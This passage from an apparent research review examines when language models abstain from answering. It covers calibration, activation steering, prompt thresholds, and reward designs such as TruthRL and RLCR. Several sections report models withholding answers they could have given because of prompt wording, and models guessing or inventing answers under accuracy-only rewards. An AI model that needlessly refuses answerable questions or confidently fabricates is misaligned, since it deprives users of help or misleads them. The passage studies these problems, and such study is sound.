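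GPT-4o could have chosen better which questions to answer, according to a rough calculation that is not in Kumaran and colleagues' paper. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 on the 1,000 test questions. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 82%. The paper's main text reports an AUROC of 0.90, measured on the questions used for calibration, which would raise the estimate to 94%. Answering a random 43% of the questions would have given 63.7%, so GPT-4o's 69.1% is closer to random choice than to what its confidence scores would have allowed.

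The coefficients in the paper's supplement put the indifference point at about 77% when the regression includes every predictor, but at 56% when confidence is the only one. The true value is probably in between. The confidence scores were well calibrated, so GPT-4o's average confidence must have been close to its accuracy of 64%, and it abstained on slightly more than half of the questions.

### Changing the signal inside the model

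Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal signal directly, using a technique called activation steering. This requires access to a model's activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. From the questions the model had answered correctly, they picked 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a direction that should correspond to higher confidence. They then added a small multiple of this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 other questions.

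Without steering, Gemma 3 abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a mediation analysis, Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

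The experiment shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstention option, so the direction may partly represent a readiness to choose option 5. The mediation analysis has a similar problem, because its main route includes the change in the probability of option 5, which is very close to the outcome it is meant to explain. Steering towards low confidence also made Gemma 3 only slightly more accurate on the questions it answered. It got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% when it answered about a third.

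### The separate role of stated confidence

After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were a poor guide to whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the corrected token probabilities. Even so, every model was more likely to abstain when its stated confidence was low, after the researchers had accounted for token probability.

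The researchers then trained probes on Gemma 3's activations from just before it answered. The probes recovered a good part of both kinds of confidence but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59). The information they recovered about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. Other information in the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers removed the effect of both measures. Whether Gemma 3 declines therefore depends heavily on something that neither confidence measure captures and that the researchers could not identify.

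### Thresholds in the instructions

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues did give the models a threshold, T, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They told the models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right, and to choose option 5 if that likelihood was below T. Option 5 now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, so choosing it was a form of deferral.

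All four models abstained more as T rose, and their first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they declined, but they did not apply the threshold exactly. A model that is 80% confident should answer whenever T is below 80. At that confidence, GPT-4o's fitted curve has it abstaining half the time when T is only 46. The figure was 54 for Gemma 3, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the instruction. With T at 0, GPT-4o should have answered every question, but its curve implies that it declined about 70% of those on which its confidence was 40%. Each 10-point increase in T raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1 point.

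Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions under the first version of this prompt until T reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when T was 100. For the main experiment they used the paraphrase that raised the rate to 100%, so Gemma 3's results in this phase come from a wording chosen because it made the model abstain.

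### The known-name circuit

In ordinary use, a question comes without answer options, and a model can decline before it has a particular answer to assess. In interpretability work published in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns of activation that tend to occur with a particular concept, and worked out which features strengthen or suppress others.

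"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Any message from a user activates "can't answer" features, which lead to an apology. If the question concerns a person or subject the model has learned about, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" ones and the model replies. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it apologised and declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, seemingly at random.

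This would also explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. His familiar name activated some of the "known answer" features and weakened the default of declining, although the model apparently could not recall a paper by him. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. On this account, the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, so the model may invent an answer when a name is familiar but it cannot recall the fact.

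The researchers thought they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity.

Other models provide similar evidence. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues found directions that distinguish known from unknown names in a base model, which has not yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot. Steering the chat version along these directions made it decline questions about names it knew or invent facts about names it didn't know. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

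But a model may still answer when its activations show that a name is unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Their activations separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 even in the smallest model. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once.

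A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), covered twelve models from four families. Activations distinguished real names from invented ones in every family, but only Gemma 4 12B declined without special prompting or steering. Steering it towards unfamiliarity at a single layer raised how often it declined on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to 0%. The familiarity signal seems to be common, and a model's training seems to determine whether the signal leads it to decline.

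The Polish models also show that familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about the person. Under a strict standard, the largest model gave fully correct answers for 19 of 42 famous athletes and the smallest for none, although the activations of both clearly marked the names as familiar. Predicting which answers about famous athletes would be right was much harder than telling famous names from invented ones.

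Models sometimes invent an answer even when they have the relevant fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from the instruction-tuned versions, the model had given the correct answer substantial probability just before it committed to a wrong one. This share rose with model size. The model chose a wrong answer because the correct one's probability was spread over several wordings. In such cases, a "known answer" signal would be correct, and the error arises later.

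### When an extra option is enough

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often abstain because of how a prompt is written, an effect it calls Abstention Inflation. The revised version tests three models from 2026 on 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion that is either true or false. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder of the two problem sets, where it chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. On four-option exam questions, the models rarely chose the extra option.

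When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models had withheld answers they were able to give. This can be true of only some of the answers, because guessing gets half of true-or-false problems right. Models that knew the answer to about a third of the problems and guessed the rest would also get about 66% right. With a threshold of 75%, a model would be right to withhold answers that have a 66% chance of being correct.

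It is also doubtful whether all these choices were abstentions. In both problem sets, "Unknown" is normally one of the correct answers and means that the premises don't settle the matter. Ling and colleagues left those problems out of the main test, but the models were not given this information. Adding a third option to "True" and "False" makes the task harder, because a model then has to establish that the premises settle the question instead of assuming it. This might explain why the extra option had so little effect on exam questions, where "Unknown" is rarely a plausible answer. It would also fit the models' own explanations, which attributed the fault to the problem at least 94.6% of the time when Ling and colleagues asked whether it lay with the model or the problem.

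Some results are harder to explain this way. Ling and colleagues ran a classifier on the models' written reasoning. In 40.6% of the abstentions, it labelled the reasoning as supporting the correct answer, even though the model chose "Unknown". The classifier is a rough tool, since it failed to find the correct answer in about a third of the reasoning that the models wrote when "Unknown" was not an option. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, which suggests that they learned to do so in training. The gap largely closed in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

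### How confidence and wording combine

These findings are compatible if confidence influences which questions a model declines, while its training and the wording of the prompt largely determine how many. In Kumaran and colleagues' second phase, the same prompt produced abstention rates from 4% to 82% across models, but each of the four models they analysed was more likely to decline when its confidence was low. Ling and colleagues' models were also selective, choosing the extra option more often on problems that needed more steps, and much more often when "Unknown" was the correct answer.

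A change of wording can alter a model's threshold, its confidence or both. "Better to be safe than sorry" suggests a higher penalty for errors and so a higher threshold, while a warning that some questions have no correct answer is a reason for lower confidence. Kumaran and colleagues' second-phase prompt included both sentences, so their data don't show how much each contributed. Until someone tests each sentence alone, with the same model and questions, it would be a mistake to compare GPT-4o's 77% directly with the thresholds that psychologists have estimated for people deciding whether to report a memory.

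An unprompted "I don't know" is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it sounds. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it answered 30.0% correctly and declined 56.6%. If it was right and wrong on the same questions in both phases, its first-phase answers were wrong on about 40% of the questions it later declined, compared with 31% of those it chose to answer.

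## Telling a language model the threshold in the prompt

Someone who knows how serious an error would be can say so in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that tests of language models do this with "open-rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. Students usually know when an exam penalises wrong answers, and they guess accordingly. Tests of language models have usually applied penalties only during grading, so the model could not take them into account.

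Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reproduces the prompt wording. For a threshold of 75%, the prompt is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a statement that an abstention counts as 75% correct. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their prompts, because accuracy scores reward guessing. With no threshold in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and withheld the other 63.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it scored higher on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers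 by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2, so the exact version is uncertain.) The team tested whether a stated rule would make a simple method of reducing errors look worthwhile to a developer. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise.

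Without a stated rule or the check, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.71 points per question when errors carried no penalty, so it got 71% right. With an error penalty of 1, it averaged 0.43. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so the answers are the same whatever its size, and the difference of 0.28 is the share of questions it got wrong. It withheld an answer on the remaining 1%. With the check, it averaged 0.61 and 0.52, which implies 61% right, 9% wrong and 30% withheld. For an error penalty of L, the score is therefore 0.71 − 0.28L without the check and 0.61 − 0.09L with it.

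| Error penalty L | Gemini 3 Pro alone | With the two-answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| 9 | −1.81 | −0.20 |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of about 0.5. The check withheld another 29 answers per 100 questions, and 10 of them would have been right. Answers that are right about a third of the time are worth giving only if the threshold is below a third, which means a penalty below about 0.5. At L = 9, the check still loses points because 87% of the remaining answers are right and the threshold is 90%.

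The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the prompt stated the rule, using the second answer raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, Kalai and colleagues used a different technique, in which the prompt forbade abstaining and the model picked the better of its two answers. The original check would still have lowered accuracy. Stating the rule lets a developer turn the check off when abstaining earns nothing.

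Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. The next table compares scores with and without a stated rule, both without the check. The figures without a rule for L = 3 and L = 9 are approximate and are calculated in the same way as Gemini's above. The figures with a rule are Kalai and colleagues' results as Moon quotes them.

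| Model | L = 1, no rule | L = 1, rule | L = 3, no rule | L = 3, rule | L = 9, no rule | L = 9, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped, and at a penalty of 9 it cut the losses of every model except Gemini 3 Pro by more than half. But all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 3 Pro averaged −1.50 points per question, which means it got at least a sixth of the questions wrong. At most 75% of the answers it gave were right, while the 90% threshold requires more than 90%.

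Kalai and colleagues treat the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model with accurate confidence would also lose points if it didn't apply the threshold, so we can't tell the two problems apart from the scores alone.

### Prompts that state only the penalty

RiskEval, Wang and colleagues' test of ten models, gave a more pessimistic result. Neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. The prompt gave the points for each outcome but no threshold, so the models had to work out the threshold, L/(1 + L), themselves. The prompt also included the instruction "provide your best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. A second version instructed the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

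Wang and colleagues also counted how often each model's decisions matched those implied by its own stated confidence. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of DeepSeek-V3.2's decisions in reasoning mode matched. Its stated confidence averaged 76%, well below the threshold of at least 91%, yet it kept answering. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next reached 49%, but largely because it was more overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 94%, so its confidence met the threshold more often.

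GPT-5-mini, which was in both sets of experiments, declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions when given no rule. In RiskEval, like the other models, it answered nearly everything on the hardest exam. SimpleQA tests recall of short facts, whereas that exam has expert-level problems from dozens of fields. The difference could come from the questions or from the prompt, and neither experiment separates the two.

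According to Moon's summary, two other studies fall between these results. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, though not as much as the scoring justified. The models chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A model that applied the rule would respond equally to a penalty of 3 and a reward of 0.75, since both imply the same threshold.

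### Small open models and the words "I abstain"

Moon's November 2026 study tested whether a rise in abstention means a model is following the threshold. Its main experiments used 12 small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from each of four open families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The three models in each family came from different stages of the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Moon gave them 500 trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule, then repeated the questions with one more line in the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions the models abstained on.

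| Stated threshold | Rule only | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the models' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, even though a higher threshold requires more certainty.

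Other changes of wording also had larger effects than the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the model abstained 24% of the time when the prompt stated the rule as a penalty of 3 points, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. Asking for a reply of only a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, without giving a threshold, raised it to 55%.

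Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to increase. But Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and some of these abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. The same increase in the threshold changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 percentage points across the eight models.

### Three requirements for following a threshold

Moon argues that a model can follow a stated threshold only if it treats abstaining as an available reply, compares the threshold with a probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability and acts on it. Naming "I abstain" as an option in the prompt helps only with the first condition, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that the model is using the threshold.

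We can check whether a model applies thresholds consistently without knowing its confidence. A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. If it withholds the answer at 75% but gives it at 90%, no fixed level of confidence can explain both decisions. Without the "I abstain" line, Moon found such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% for the released version of OLMo 3. With the line there were few reversals, but this proves little, because a model that always abstains has none.

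Some reversals may come from the prompt itself, since a high stated threshold might make a model less sure of its answer. Others may come from chance, because many decisions were close to 50/50. When Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of questions. Chance doesn't explain why average abstention failed to rise with the threshold.

Moon then showed each model its own answer and told it the probability that the answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate its own confidence. Moon also gave it the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should change the decision from answering to abstaining if the stated probability is 70%, but should make no difference if it is 40% or 95%. Moon compared the two kinds of case to get a score that is 1 for a model that follows the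 rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

That score heavily penalizes models that respond gradually. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55%, 64% and 68%, respectively, so its switching point rose with the threshold, but not by enough. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models gave their own judgement of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test didn't isolate how they used the threshold.

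When Moon removed the question and answer and described only a quiz with a candidate answer, the average score rose to 0.182, and two of the Tulu 3 models reached about 0.5. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that models choose better when the decision is presented by itself. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present, though on only 20 questions. But when these two models judged their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points. So a model that can apply a threshold to a probability it is given can still make little use of the threshold when it has to supply the probability itself.

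The evidence on the third requirement is weaker. Moon compared the answers the models withheld with those that a cutoff on P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true, would have withheld at the same coverage. For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers than the cutoff would have. But the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the models, and it changed with the method of identifying abstentions. A search for phrases such as "I don't know" missed the many replies in which the model abstained without saying so outright.

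### Small and frontier models compared

Moon also ran the released versions of the four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. They scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, as the frontier models did in Kalai and colleagues' test. None of the small models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas the frontier models did respond to the stated threshold, though too weakly. The large models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also abstained more as the threshold rose, but didn't apply it exactly.

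The scores alone would not have shown this difference. At a penalty of 9, OLMo 3 scored −1.17, slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, by abstaining on 86% of the questions. At a threshold of 75%, it gave 24 answers, all of them wrong. The comparison is rough because the questions and graders differed from those Kalai and colleagues used. Still, a model that knows very little can get a respectable score by rarely answering.

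A model can also score well without adjusting to the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 on Moon's trivia questions at a threshold of 75%, well above the zero it would have scored by never answering. Yet it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 50% and on 37% at 90%. Its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, and happened to suit the penalty of 3 that applied at 75%.

The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for models released since. Moon's study found the flat response in open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest current models may not behave the same way.

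### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can also apply the threshold outside the prompt. Moon told the models never to abstain, converted P(True) into a calibrated probability using labelled questions, and withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold cannot increase coverage. The table compares this external cut-off with the "I abstain" prompt. Its figures are averages over the 12 small models, with scores converted to the scale on which an abstention earns 0.

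| Stated threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" prompt | Coverage, external cut-off | Score, "I abstain" prompt | Score, external cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (L = 1) | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 75% (L = 3) | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 90% (L = 9) | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The external cut-off was clearly better at a threshold of 50%, where the prompt made the models withhold many answers worth giving. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. At 90% the cut-off was slightly better than the prompt, but barely better than never answering. When Moon compared the two methods with both answering the same share of questions, neither was clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. The cut-off's advantage at 50% therefore probably came from answering more questions.

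These results depend on having enough labelled questions of the right kind. When Moon calibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the cut-off scored below zero at a threshold of 75% and did worse than the "I abstain" prompt. A cut-off calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was cautious and did no harm. For OLMo 3 at the same threshold, a cut-off based on 100 labelled questions lost points on average, while one based on 200 gained a few.

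Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence, which requires no labels. This removed about 84% of GPT-5-mini's loss on the hardest exam at penalties of 10 or more, largely by withholding more answers. An operator who knows the error penalty can compare a confidence score with the threshold in ordinary software, which looks safer than relying on the model to make the comparison. The operator can still state the rule in the prompt, as long as they check that it improves the answers.

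Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the rule. The training examples stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the model learned to answer only when its calibrated P(True) was above the stated threshold. It then answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50%, 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and 0% at 90%. But at a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, when the lower threshold should have led it to answer more than at 50%. When it was asked to reply in a few words, the share it answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to about 93%.

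Training on four thresholds worked better than training on two. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 5% at a threshold of 75%, and reversals almost disappeared. The model also scored above zero at two thresholds it hadn't seen, 40% and 60%. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough, and asking for a short reply again made it answer 93% of questions. This was a single training run, on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain the improvement. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with only the two training thresholds. At the unseen threshold of 75%, training raised its score from −0.05 to +0.09.

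## Training a language model to abstain

Accuracy scores reward guessing, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. This scoring affects a model's ranking on tests, and because developers often use the same grades as a reward in training, it also trains the model to guess.

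### How accuracy rewards remove abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model typically gives several responses to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose eight responses include two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above average, and each wrong answer or abstention is 0.25 below. The six attempts total 0.5 points above average (2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25), and the two abstentions total 0.5 below. The model therefore learns to attempt the question more often, even though two thirds of its attempts are wrong.

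On questions the model never gets right, every response scores 0, so there is no difference to learn from and nothing brings abstention back.

Telling the finished model about a penalty often fails to undo this. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, 1,273 medical exam questions with an "I don't know" option and penalties of up to 100 points. None of the models abstained. On harder science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 21% at a penalty of 100, compared with 5% when the prompt gave no penalty.

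### Fine-tuning on what the model gets wrong

The earliest methods used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Developers tested the model on questions with known answers, then wrote examples that expressed doubt wherever it had failed. R-Tuning and honesty fine-tuning, both from 2024, worked this way. In the form of R-Tuning that Zhang and colleagues reproduced, each example contains the correct answer and a question about certainty, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly by itself or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. After training, an "unsure" reply counts as an abstention.

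The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, −Σ log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the example response. Suppose the model was right on 70% of a group of similar questions, so 70% of the example responses say "sure", and it now gives "sure" a probability s on all of them. The average loss for that word is −0.7 log s − 0.3 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.7. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model how much probability to give "sure", as well as the phrase itself. If the model then picks the more likely phrase, its threshold is 50%.

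Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version with a much stricter standard for deciding that the model didn't know an answer. They sampled 256 answers from the model to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong.

With no documents to consult, Llama 3.1 8B got 40.1% of the factual questions in CRAG right and 44.5% wrong before training, and 25.8% right and 39.5% wrong afterwards. It attempted fewer questions after training (65%, down from 85%), but its accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 47% to 40%.

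Fine-tuning itself probably caused more of that damage than the abstentions did. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on correct answers alone, it got only 28.9% right and 71.1% wrong. Using "I don't know" labels as well lowered the share of wrong answers by 31.6 points and the share of right answers by 3.1 points. They suggest that teaching a model answers it doesn't know encourages it to make up other answers. Fine-tuning also changes what the model knows, so labels based on its earlier knowledge go out of date.

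### Rewards with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because the grader scores the model's current answers. This method needs questions whose answers software or another model can check. To make abstention worthwhile, developers deduct L points from the reward for a wrong answer, while an abstention still earns 0.

Setting L = 1 in the earlier example of eight responses makes the average −0.25. An abstention is now 0.25 above average and a wrong answer 0.75 below, so training encourages the model to abstain. If half the attempts had been right, matching the threshold L/(1 + L) = 50%, the average would have been 0 and training would not have changed the abstention rate.

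Wei and colleagues used this reward with L = 1 in their method, TruthRL. They also trained a model with a two-outcome reward, which treated abstentions as errors. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, this time given retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
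| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| Two-outcome reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The two-outcome reward gave the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-outcome reward gave 3.7 points fewer right answers but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, so it scored higher at any penalty above about 0.2. Wei and colleagues also tried a bonus for abstaining on questions where all 256 early attempts had failed. This lowered the score at L = 1 from 37.2 to 32.7 points per 100 questions, which they attribute to labels that became outdated as the model's knowledge changed.

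Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, trains a separate model for each value of the penalty L. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 2,538 others, with 16 attempts at each. The L = 0 row shows the results of ordinary accuracy training.

| L in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
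| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Training with a penalty of 1 per error nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced right answers by 19 percentage points and errors by 2.5. That change improves the score when each error subtracts 10 points, but would lower it if each error subtracted 5. At 10 points per error, the model trained for that penalty scores about 35 points per 100 problems, and the model trained for accuracy scores −26.

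The L = 1 model also tended to abstain on problems that were hard for the accuracy-trained model. Mohamadi and colleagues found that on problems where the L = 1 model abstained at least half the time, the accuracy-trained model got only 34% of its attempts right, compared with 88% overall. The error figures in the table are slightly too high, because between 10% and 21% of the answers that the grader marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

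### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to state a confidence with every answer and leave the decision to whoever sets the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR. It needs the same checkable questions, and its reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. At a confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

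If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward has to include both correctness and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty creates a similar problem. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would then earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

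Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Ordinary training for accuracy produced a model that was right 63.0% of the time, but the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A model that always claimed to be certain would produce the same figures. RLCR reached almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, with a gap of 3 points and an AUROC of 0.69.

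These models answer every question unless someone applies a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues applied thresholds to them on their mathematics problems and compared the results with those of their own models. At L = 1, RLCR with a 50% threshold got 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong, close to the 87.6% and 6.3% of the model trained for that penalty. At L = 10, RLCR with a 91% threshold got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong. The model trained for L = 10 had almost the same error rate but answered far more problems, so it scored 18.6 points more per 100 problems.

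RLCR's results at L = 2 and L = 5 were almost identical, so the model must have rarely stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. Mohamadi and colleagues applied the thresholds directly to the stated confidence. Calibrating that confidence on labelled problems first might have narrowed the gap.

### One penalty, a stated penalty or an outside cut-off

Training a separate model for every possible penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, chosen at random and stated in the prompt. As the stated penalty increased from 0 to 10, this model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained on varying penalties.

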